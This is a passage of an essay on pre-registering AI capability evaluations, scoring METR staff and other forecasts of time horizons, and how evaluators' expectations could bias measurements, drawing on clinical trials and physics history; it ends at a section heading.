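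In 1987, the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that equipoise requires uncertainty in the expert community as a whole, so an investigator can have a firm opinion as long as other competent doctors disagree. If each investigator had to be evenly balanced between the treatments, trials would hardly ever be ethical, and a single suggestive result could end one. In Benjamin and colleagues' sample, 23 of the 104 investigators gave their treatment at least a 90% chance of success, and another 16 gave it 10% or less. Trials deal with such opinions by blinding, which keeps the people who assess the outcomes from knowing who received which treatment.

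Most AI tests have no equivalent of a patient who could miss out on a better treatment, so a confident staff forecast wrongs no one. Agreement among experts isn't a good reason to skip a test, either. If everyone at an evaluator is 95% sure that a model can't help someone build a weapon, the remaining 5% chance that it can may be well worth checking.

Equipoise matters more in studies with human participants. A developer in a trial of AI coding tools has to do some tasks without them, and will resent this more if the researchers have announced that the tools cut task time by 40%. In METR's second coding study, publishing a confident forecast during recruitment would probably have made even more developers refuse to work without AI. This is a good practical reason to keep such forecasts sealed until the last participant has finished.

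### Proposals to pre-register AI evaluations

Several groups have tried to bring pre-registration into AI testing. Pre-registration means publicly fixing a study's question, outcome and analysis before collecting the data. Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue in *PREP-Eval* that AI developers have much the same incentive to report flattering results as drug companies had, and that the remedy can be similar.

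*PREP-Eval v1.0* summarizes a six-phase evaluation protocol. Evaluators write down their goals, methods and planned analysis, with reasons, and deposit the plan in a time-stamped repository before they run pilots and collect the full data. They can still change the plan, but they must explain every departure from it in the final report. They also state what would make the evaluation a success, for example how precise its estimates should be. They assess what is already understood about the system, but they do not have to say what score they expect.

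*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses experiments that treat AI models like human subjects, for instance by having them play economic games. Another run costs pennies and takes seconds, so researchers can try many prompts, models and settings and report only one combination. To show the risk, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. In some combinations the models' estimates moved strongly towards the number, in some they were unaffected, and in others they moved away from it. A researcher could pick three models from different developers that all showed anchoring and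 present this as a robust finding.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify exact model versions, full prompts, settings, rules for excluding answers and statistical tests. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and, unlike investigators registering a trial, state their hypotheses. A hypothesis such as "the model will show anchoring" is a kind of prediction, but it has no probability attached, and the researcher need not believe it.

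Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the same low cost makes it easy to search for a pleasing result and hard for readers to notice. This exchange applies only partly to METR, because launching a thousand long runs is expensive and a fixed task suite leaves less to choose, as Vaccaro acknowledges of standard benchmarks. But re-scoring a handful of finished runs costs almost nothing and can change the horizon considerably.

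The template also allows staged plans, in which researchers say beforehand what would make them change the design. For example, they might switch to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Evaluators could do the same for models that become too capable for their tasks to measure. METR could announce that it will report only a lower bound if a model solves more than a certain share of the longest tasks. It would then make that decision before seeing whether the result was awkwardly high or low.

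*Evaluation Cards* (2026) contains the proposal closest to a published staff forecast. It reviewed 52 papers on good evaluation practice and condensed 730 recommendations into a framework intended for a Delphi exercise, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing the group's. One practice in the framework is a prospective analysis plan with "externally verifiable pre-run readiness checks". The detailed version includes registering the performance evaluators expect, compared with a baseline, and reporting it later.

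This exercise is probably Evals-consensus, which the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as drawing on people from governance, academia, industry and evaluation practice. Respondents reportedly split over the externally verifiable checks. This split is weak evidence of their views on registering forecasts, because the item combines several demands. Someone might be willing to register an expected score but object to letting outsiders inspect a confidential test before it runs.

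The medical model carries over most directly to experiments with human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) links many of its recommendations to pre-registration, and recommends that researchers separate the checks they planned from those they thought of later. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), members of an international network of government institutes accept that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, which is a more modest commitment.

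Registration has drawbacks that concern medical researchers less. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* came out against a registry, mainly because it would take a lot of work and many researchers would have to join. It also noted that some results are too dangerous to publish, and that publishing nothing after registering a test can itself reveal information. If an evaluator registers a test of whether a model can design a pathogen and then releases no results, people will draw their own conclusions. Sealing the plan and disclosing it later, or only to a trusted third party, would avoid most of this problem.

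### A plan or a prediction

The medical precedent gives evaluators a strong reason to publish their plans. Choosing an outcome after seeing the data misleads readers in the same way whether the data come from patients or from programming tasks. METR's motives differ from a drug company's because it does not sell the models it tests. But evaluators' reputations depend partly on their trend lines, and their staff have opinions, so a rule for re-scoring suspicious runs is more credible if it was set before anyone knew which way it would move the result.

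The precedent gives much less support for publishing predictions. Medical researchers have managed for two decades with public plans and no required forecasts. They routinely disclose only one expectation, the effect they assumed, because the sample size depends on it. By analogy, evaluators should disclose the expectations that shaped their test, such as the range of horizons a task suite is meant to cover, but the analogy doesn't extend to a staff member's guess about the next model.

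Studies of forecasting provide the better argument for recording such guesses. Benjamin and colleagues collected investigators' forecasts privately and scored them afterwards. This showed how optimistic investigators are and how much useful information their forecasts still contain, and nobody had to publish a forecast before the result.

An evaluator that publishes forecasts before measuring the results needs a registered plan more than an evaluator that keeps its forecasts private does. If the scoring rules aren't fixed, staff could choose rules that move the result towards the published forecast.

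## Writing a forecast that can be settled and scored

Staff need to set the rules for judging a forecast before the result arrives, just as they do for scoring a model. The forecast "METR's time horizon will pass 32 hours by the end of 2026" includes a number and a date, but it doesn't specify which horizon counts, for which models, on which tasks, or who decides. Nearly all of these details came to matter in 2026.

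### What the question has to fix

A forecaster first chooses the quantity to predict. "50% time horizon" isn't specific enough, because the horizon depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A working year is about 2,000 hours, more than 80 times the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January for the same date. The two forecasts are compatible because Cotra's was about METR's tasks.

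The horizon also depends on the statistical method used to calculate it. Fithian tested a version of METR's curve in which success falls off equally steeply for every model as tasks get longer. This version, which METR had already tried in a research note, predicted unseen results better than METR's original formula on 11 of 12 measures. If METR switched to it halfway through a forecast, the horizons would change even if the models stayed the same. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, so a 25-hour horizon would become 32 to 37 hours.

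A forecast's threshold has to be within the range the test can measure. The poll of METR's staff used thresholds of 16 and 32 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current tasks. METR listed the model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, which doesn't quite establish that it had surpassed 16. That result also doesn't settle Manifold's market on the best horizon by August 2026, because the market's top two brackets are 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more.

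Corrections can also move a result across a threshold. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Manifold has a bracket boundary at exactly 12 hours. A forecast question should therefore state whether the first or the corrected figure counts, and that the question resolves on the point estimate regardless of the confidence interval.

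Dates can make a forecast hard to settle because a model's release, its measurement and the publication of the result can be months apart. METR (2026) dated its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and published them on November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. Manifold's question covers models released by August 31 and allows two more months for results to appear. METR's next big update came on November 20, about three weeks after that deadline. Cotra avoided this problem by asking for the longest horizon reported by 11:59 pm Pacific time on December 31.

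The question should also count only models with a "reported" horizon, because METR doesn't test every model and a question about the best horizon of any model couldn't be settled. METR warns that "comprehensive coverage is not something we can promise", and in spring 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. As Fithian notes, the chart then ended with Mythos in May, so it had no figure for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol. The question should cover early versions too, since METR sometimes tests a snapshot that differs from the public model.

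The version of the task suite can affect how a forecast resolves. In January 2026 METR moved from suite 1.0 to 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes to the end of 2026 gives about 15 hours at the old rate and about 23 at the new one, so the change of suite alone was enough to move it past the poll's first threshold.

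METR wrote that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the better suite was worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That trade is sensible for measurement, but it can make a forecast harder to settle, so the forecast question needs a rule for deciding when a new suite still counts.

A forecast also needs a rule for what happens if the thing being forecast disappears. In the 2025 forecasting survey that Cotra took part in, one question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category in April, and the organizers left the question unresolved. Voiding a question is fair as long as the conditions for doing so are written down beforehand. Otherwise people will be tempted to call a question ambiguous when they dislike the answer.

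Finally, someone has to decide, and the question should name them. For a forecast about 2027, the full wording might be:

> Will METR publish, by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2027, a 50% time horizon above 500 hours for a model then available to the public? The first published point estimate counts, and so does a result reported as "at least 500 hours". If METR changes its tasks, the new figure counts only if METR has measured five or more older models on both the old and new tasks and their time horizons changed by a median of less than a third. If METR publishes no figure that counts, the question is void. A named person outside METR will decide the outcome by January 31, 2028.

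The move from suite 1.0 to 1.1 would have narrowly passed this test. The median change was 29% for the seven models with figures for both versions in METR's table.

### When the evaluator controls the answer

Unlike most forecasters, an evaluator can influence what it predicts, even when it acts honestly, because it chooses which models to test, when to publish, and whether a new measure counts as a continuation of the old one.

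METR's rule is to publish "once a model is public" and METR has "a time horizon estimate that we can stand behind". This is a good rule for a research organization, which shouldn't publish numbers it doubts. But staff have to judge whether they can stand behind an estimate, and when a forecast is pending, they are also deciding who was right. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so if a question closes on December 31, their choice in mid-December of which model to evaluate first could also settle it.

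Jurkovic, who ran the staff poll, published the measured results a year later with Kinniment and other colleagues in the November 2026 update. Nothing suggests that the poll affected the work. In a small organization, the people interested enough to forecast a measurement will often be the people who carry it out.

Promising to publish a figure by a fixed date would push an evaluator's staff to release numbers they don't trust. It is better to accept more void questions and have someone other than staff decide how questions resolve. An outside resolver can help with the wording but can't make METR test a model. For the statistics, the question can name a fixed version of METR's public analysis code, which anyone could run on the released data. Measuring some older models on both the old and new suites, as METR did in January, helps the resolver decide whether the new suite is comparable.

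Questions about single tasks, such as the two that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed, are easier to settle because the answers don't depend on a fitted curve or on which tasks are in the suite. But few readers care how a model does on a text-based adventure game, while many care about its time horizon.

### Scoring the staff poll

On a single question, the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0). An alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and someone who answers 50% gets a logarithmic score of 0.69.

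Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is *b* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *b*.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident mistakes differently. If something happens that a forecaster called 1% likely, the Brier score is 0.98, and it is hardly any worse if the forecast was 0.1%. The logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. This makes the logarithmic score better for questions where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand is important, such as whether a model can help build a weapon. The logarithmic score is infinite when a forecaster says 0% and is wrong, which is a good reason not to let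 staff enter 0%.

On average, the staff gave a 68% chance that the horizon would be above 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would be above 32 hours. These forecasts imply a median of about 22 hours, because 50% is 18/39, or 0.46, of the way from 68% to 29%, and 0.46 of a doubling above 16 hours is 16 × 2^0.46.

The November results appear to have passed both thresholds. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, states that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is presumably the 50% horizon. If it were the 80% horizon, the 50% horizon would be even longer and the answers would be the same.

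On that reading, the staff's Brier scores are (0.68 − 1)², or 0.10, for the first question and (0.29 − 1)², or 0.50, for the second. The logarithmic scores are 0.39 and 1.24. The average Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than answering 50% to both. If the horizon had been 31 hours, the average would have been much better, at 0.09. A two-hour difference doesn't justify changing one's opinion of METR's staff that much when the error bars are so wide. Even if the margin of error were proportionally as narrow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 on suite 1.1, a 40-hour estimate would have an interval from about 21 to 91 hours.

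These scores are for the average forecast, and individuals may have done worse. If the 29% is the average of three forecasts of 97% and seven of 0%, the mean individual score on the second question was 0.70.

The poll also depended on METR reporting "something analogous" to its old metric, which staff thought about 60% likely. If the new suite, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, counts as analogous, staff get the two scores above and a score of 0.16 for the 60% forecast. If it doesn't, the threshold questions are void and staff get only a score of 0.36 for the 60% forecast.

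The result probably should count. Jurkovic had doubts because there were too few long tasks, and METR has since made more. The scale is still human working time, and Newsroom America calls the result an updated version of the same plot. The best argument against counting it is that METR also tested models on open-ended tasks that need judgement, where they did much worse, and a horizon that included those tasks would measure something different. Someone other than Jurkovic should decide, but the poll didn't specify who.

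The question closes on December 31, 2026, so all of this is provisional. A correction could still change the answers, but a new model could only raise the record. The March correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by about a sixth, and a cut of the same proportion would reduce 40 hours to about 33.

### Scoring Cotra's forecasts

Cotra's January forecast gave percentiles (15, 24 and about 40 hours) instead of probabilities for fixed thresholds. A result of about 40 hours would be at the 80th percentile, a horizon Cotra thought would be too long for METR to bound accurately. About one in five results should fall at or above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile, so this result would mean the forecast was too low, but it wouldn't suggest overconfidence.

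Interpolating between the percentiles as before gives roughly a 76% chance of passing 16 hours and 33% of passing 32. The Brier scores are 0.06 and 0.45, a little better than the staff's. Cotra had about one more month of information, including the result for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra mentioned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours and that these would somewhat change the distribution, but set no rule for handling the change.

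Compared with a result of 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and Cotra's March guess of over 100 hours was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The March correction may therefore turn out to be less accurate than the January forecast.

The March guess may also be impossible to score. Cotra gave no probability, and the guess was about the horizon agents would have "if we could measure this", so the true value could be higher than anything METR reports. That is a reasonable way to talk about a saturated test, but it means no published number can clearly prove the guess wrong, and this is the only one of Cotra's two horizon forecasts that counts as a staff forecast.

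### What to compare the scores with

A score of 0.50 is hard to interpret unless we know how others would have scored on the same question. The easiest comparison is with a trend projection. The seven-month doubling time pointed to about 10 hours at the end of 2026, and the four-month one to about 27. The 3.6-month rate gives about 36 hours, but it isn't a fair baseline because nobody knew that rate when the staff answered.

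Scoring a projection requires converting it to a probability, which means assuming a spread. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that fits both of the staff's answers has a standard deviation of about one doubling, and the table below gives the projections the same spread. The table also includes Manifold's traders, using market prices from the second half of 2025. The traders were forecasting results for models released by the end of August, four months before the staff's deadline. At a four-month doubling time, 8 hours in August corresponds to 16 in December, so the table uses the traders' 66% for at least 8 hours and 22% for at least 16.

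| Forecast | Above 16 hours | Above 32 hours | Brier scores if both happened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven-month doubling | 25% | 5% | 0.56 and 0.91 |
| Manifold traders, adjusted | 66% | 22% | 0.12 and 0.61 |
| METR staff | 68% | 29% | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| Cotra, January | 76% | 33% | 0.06 and 0.45 |
| Four-month doubling | 79% | 41% | 0.05 and 0.35 |

The staff's forecast was less accurate than a simple extension of the four-month trend, though far more accurate than an extension of the seven-month trend. It fell between the two and close to the forecast of the traders, who had no inside information, so there is no sign here that working at METR helped.

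There also isn't much sign that it didn't. Both questions are about the same number, and any horizon that passes 32 hours has already passed 16. In effect, the table ranks everyone by how fast they expected progress to be. Progress was fast that year, and a slow year would have reversed the order.

Demonstrating forecasting skill can take dozens of questions. Suppose a forecaster says 70% for events that happen 70% of the time. Their Brier score is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The advantage is 0.04 per question, but the standard deviation of the score is about 0.18. For the advantage to be twice its standard error, the forecaster needs (2 × 0.18/0.04)², or roughly 80, independent questions.

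METR added horizons for about 20 models between March 2025 and May 2026, but forecasts of them would be far from independent, because one error about the trend or the task suite would affect them all. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two. An evaluator that wants a meaningful record should have its staff forecast for years and on many different things, such as results on single tasks, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, how long human testers will take, and how often models will cheat.

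Outside forecasters are a harder baseline to beat than a trend line, and their predictions were good in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed that year's survey, which 421 people answered. The organizers had recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
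| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which was announced shortly after the survey opened. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but still ranked third among the 421 entries. Without the other entries for comparison, her forecasts would look poor.

The fitted curves of Pimpale and colleagues had given 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, within a few points of the crowd, and they missed in the same directions. On these two benchmarks at least, surveying several hundred people added little to extrapolating a curve. The crowd did worse where there was less of a trend to extrapolate. Its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given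 forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Question writers should check the background numbers as carefully as the wording.

Some of the results were also incomplete or later revised. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. Some respondents had forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, and stating this limit on the survey form could have prevented that.

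AI models can provide another baseline. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters written descriptions of AI experiments, with dataset names removed, and asked them to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100. Six graduate students and a professor each forecast 20 results. They were off by 19.6 points on average, hardly better than the 21.7 from guessing the overall average every time. GPT-5 was off by 13.6 on the same 140 results. Its average error was about the same, 14.0, on 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed.

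METR's staff would probably do better than those seven people, because they would know which test they were forecasting and how earlier models had done on it. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a current model could be given the same information. On the day its staff make their forecasts, an evaluator could give a current model the same question and the public data, then store both forecasts together. If the staff can't do better than the model over a few dozen varied questions, readers have little reason to treat the staff's forecasts as inside knowledge.

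## Keeping the forecast from bending the measurement

An expectation effect is a shift in a measurement towards what the measurer expected to find. It can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to treat surprising results differently from expected ones. Staff who have made a forecast know exactly which results would surprise them.

### How careful people end up with the expected answer

People look for mistakes when a result seems wrong and usually move on when it seems right, so they find the bugs that move a result away from what they expected and miss the ones that move it closer. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), an essay on the history of physical constants, calls this asymmetric error checking. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* gives the example of an early measurement of the pressure of light, in which Nichols and Hull reported agreement with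 theory to within 1%. Others later found several slips in the calculation, including logarithms to the wrong base, and correcting them widened the gap to 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if the slips had spoiled the agreement.

Staff can also bias a result toward their forecast by choosing when to stop measuring. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 10 hours, and any single measurement is equally likely to come out at 8 or 12. Staff who expect 12 publish a 12 straight away. If they get an 8, they look for faults, measure again and publish whatever the second attempt gives. They will publish 12 three times in four, and their published results will average 11. Staff who expect 8 and do the same will average 9. Each decision is easy to defend, since a surprising result is a good reason to check.

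Expectations also affect how people record what they see. Jeng describes a review of 21 psychology studies in which human observers and machines both recorded the same responses. About two-thirds of the observers' recording errors favored their own hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would have split evenly.

### Evidence from rats, patients and physics

In the best-known experiment on expectation effects, from 1963, Rosenthal and Fode gave 12 psychology students five rats each to train in a maze. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to run mazes well and the other half that theirs had been bred to run them badly, but all the rats were of the same strain. The supposedly bright rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day and the supposedly dull ones about 1.5. In a follow-up, students trained rats to press levers. According to *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating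 Confirmation Bias)*, every group that believed its rats were bright got better performance than the groups that believed theirs were dull.

The maze experiment was small, because the independent cases are the students, six on each side, and not the 60 rats. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, repeated another of Rosenthal and Fode's studies, in which experimenters collected ratings of photographs, and found no sign that the experimenters' expectations affected the ratings.

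A more recent experiment is closer to AI testing because a machine took the measurements. Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, used infrared sensors to time people walking after a word task that hinted at old age. The hint slowed people down only when the researchers had led the experimenters to expect slower walking. Presumably, the experimenters behaved differently and the walkers responded. Rosenthal and Fode's students likewise said they had handled the "bright" rats more gently. Automatic scoring can't prevent this, because the expectation changes the performance before the machine scores it. The same could happen in an AI evaluation, since staff who expect a strong model may work harder to elicit its abilities.

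The best evidence on human scoring comes from clinical trials in which two people assess the same patients and only one of them knows who received which treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analyzed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36% measured as an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%), or 22% measured as a relative risk.

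In a typical trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed the difference. Among treated patients, the assessors who knew the treatment counted 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors did, and even among the controls they counted 18% fewer.

Hróbjartsson later worked on a much larger study that found no such bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials with blinded assessors to trials on the same question with unblinded assessors. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the average ratio between their results was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no bias and 0.64 would match the earlier finding. But the trials may have differed in other ways, and researchers may take more trouble to blind the trials that need it most.

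Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids that problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding and found larger effects in comparisons of this kind. Across 83 trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors, the pooled exaggeration was 14%, which is probably a better guide than 36% or zero.

Software scores most of METR's tasks, and scoring them should introduce almost no bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found clear bias for subjective outcomes, but negligible average bias when studies mixed subjective and objective ones. The clinical findings matter for runs that a person has to judge.

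Some expectation effects in physics have lasted for years. In 1935, a team in California put the speed of light at 299,774 kilometres per second. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists later results from different equipment: 299,771 in both 1937 and 1940, and 299,776 in 1941. From 1947, newer methods moved the accepted value to about 299,792. Raymond Birge, the physicist who had recommended the lower figure, later noted that eight results from four different methods had agreed twice as well as their margins of error implied. He explained that an experimenter keeps searching for faults until the result is close to the accepted value, then stops.

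Part of the later embarrassment arose because Birge had given the 1935 result a margin of only 6 kilometres per second, treating its more scattered observations as bad data. With all the data, the margin was about 13, and the modern value differs from the 1935 result by less than one and a half times that.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff plotted this history in 1986 and examined other constants too. According to Jeng's summary, the results for all but one of the constants were more spread out around the correct value than their margins of error implied. That shows overconfidence, which can occur without expectations influencing the results. The exception was a set of comparisons between two versions of the ohm, which should have given a ratio of exactly one. The results clustered so tightly around one that the probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 200. This is the strongest evidence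 of bias in their data, because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analyzed 41,000 measurements from several fields. When several laboratories had measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results, 12% of pairs differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. In particle physics, where previous results are usually known, only 2.4% did. Knowing the expected answer may pull results together, though particle physicists may also be better at estimating their uncertainty. National standards laboratories, which should be good at estimating uncertainty, still had a rate of 6.2%.

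The problem may also affect more recent measurements. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) suggests that astronomers' estimates of the distance to a nearby galaxy were grouped too tightly around a popular value, and points out that an investigator can easily choose inputs that produce that value.

For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of an accepted value is a published trend line. METR's staff know what result the trend line predicts for the next model, so they would have an expectation even if METR banned forecasts.

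### Where discretion enters an AI evaluation

METR's account of its process shows several points where staff have to use judgement. The table shows which way their expectations would probably bias the result at each point. There is no evidence that METR's staff have made any of these errors.

| Decision | If the result looks lower than forecast | If it looks higher than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop improving the scaffold on practice tasks | Staff keep working, which raises the horizon | Staff stop early and miss possible gains |
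| Which runs to restart and which tasks to repair | They look for faults that made the model fail | They look for faults that made a task too easy |
| Whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text it can process) | They allow more, which can raise the horizon | They leave the limit alone |
| Whether a suspicious success was cheating | They give the model the benefit of the doubt | They turn more successes into failures |
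| Whether the estimate is fit to publish | They wait and check again | They wait and check again |

Elicitation is probably the step that a forecast could affect most, because staff can always try another scaffold. METR chooses among several, including the Claude Code and Codex tools that developers sell with their models, and makes changes to address "spurious failures". It does this on practice tasks, which limits the problem because staff can't keep adjusting until the final horizon matches a forecast if they haven't seen that horizon yet. But they can see whether the model is doing worse than they expected, and a forecast could affect how long they keep making changes.

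Restarts happen after the main runs have begun, when staff can see some results. METR says its infrastructure sometimes breaks and tasks sometimes need fixing. Repairing a broken task is right whether it raises or lowers the horizon, but looking for broken tasks only among the failures, or only among the successes, biases the result.

The review for cheating, in which several people check the flagged runs, is the step most like the clinical trials. In the toy example at the start of the report, an agent with 60 runs had a horizon of two hours. If strict reviewers count two of its six long successes as failures, the horizon falls to about 1 hour 38 minutes. If two of the long failures become successes, perhaps because staff repair a task, the horizon rises to about 2 hours 29 minutes. Two runs are about 3% of the total, the same share as in the typical clinical trial.

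These shifts are small compared with METR's margins of error, which METR has put at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. But random errors tend to cancel out across many models, while a bias towards the forecast would not. If staff expected every model to fall on the trend line, this bias would make progress look steadier than it was, and METR might be slow to notice that progress had sped up.

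Some choices carry less risk because METR makes them once for all models. For instance, using the arithmetic mean of people's times on a task instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. That would change every model's horizon, but staff can't use it to make a forecast about one model look accurate unless they switch methods partway through.

In the decision to publish, a forecast affects when a result appears more than whether it is high or low. An organization may immediately publish a result that matches the forecast but hold one that is far off for more checks. If some of the delayed results never appear, the forecasts will look more accurate in the published record than they were.

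### Does publishing the forecast make it worse?

All of these effects could occur even if nobody wrote the forecast down. Publishing it could add to them, because the forecasters would have a reputation to protect and colleagues with no view of their own would learn what the forecasters expected.

A case from physics shows how learning someone else's number might affect a researcher's own measurements. Jeng recounts that around 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected a magnetic property of the electron to equal 1 and measured 1.02. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of their result, he repeated his work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. But the number that apparently influenced Barnett was a published measurement, which carries more authority than a forecast.

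There is less evidence on reputation. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had students judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own answers gave in to the group much less often. Signing the answers and handing them in made little further difference compared with writing them on a sheet the students expected to throw away. If the same is true of forecasts, writing them down creates most of the commitment, and sealing them won't prevent it. But the students in this study were resisting other people's wrong answers rather than data.

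Schoorman (1988), in *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals*, studied supervisors' ratings of 354 clerical workers. Supervisors who had helped decide on a hire and favored the person later gave higher performance ratings than supervisors who had not taken part, while those who had opposed the hire gave lower ones. Some supervisors may have been right about the workers, or got on better with the people they chose. Even so, the study is a reason not to let forecasters grade the results they predicted.

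Neither study compares published with private forecasts among people who then run a test. Publishing a forecast probably adds less bias than the expectation itself, and matters most when managers decide whether an embarrassing result is ready to release. Publication could also reduce bias, because staff may worry that a result exactly matching their public forecast will look suspicious, and so check it more carefully than they otherwise would.

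### Agencies that forecast what they measure

The US Department of Agriculture has this problem on a much larger scale. Its statistics service forecasts the corn and soybean harvests every month from August to November, then in January publishes an estimate of the actual harvest. Isengildina, Irwin and Good found in *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?* (2006) that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction.

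That shouldn't happen if each forecast makes full use of the available information. Suppose the evidence in September justifies raising a forecast by 8%, but officials raise it by only 4%, then by 2% in October and 1% in November. Anyone who saw the September increase could have predicted the later ones. Officials may have been reluctant to move far from their last published number. Another possible cause is that the farmers who answer the department's surveys are slow to report an unusually good or bad crop.

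Smoothed forecasts don't show that the department distorts its final measurement. It bases the January figure on a larger survey of farmers, and it later checks soybean production against records of how much was crushed, exported and left in storage. If officials had adjusted the harvest figure to suit their forecasts, it would eventually conflict with those records. METR has no equivalent records for checking a time horizon, so how it conducts the original measurement matters more.

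In Britain, the Office for National Statistics measures the economy, and since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecasts, which the Treasury used to make. The law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year, and it has to use another organization's figures to do so. The reform was intended to keep ministers from influencing the forecasts, but it also means that forecasters can't adjust the results.

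Even this separation is incomplete. The first official estimates of government borrowing include taxes that people owe but haven't yet paid, and statisticians use the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts to estimate some of them. Until the statisticians substitute actual receipts a few months later, the forecasts are part of the measurement used to judge them. The statistics office discloses this, so users know to wait for the revised figures.

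### A procedure for evaluators

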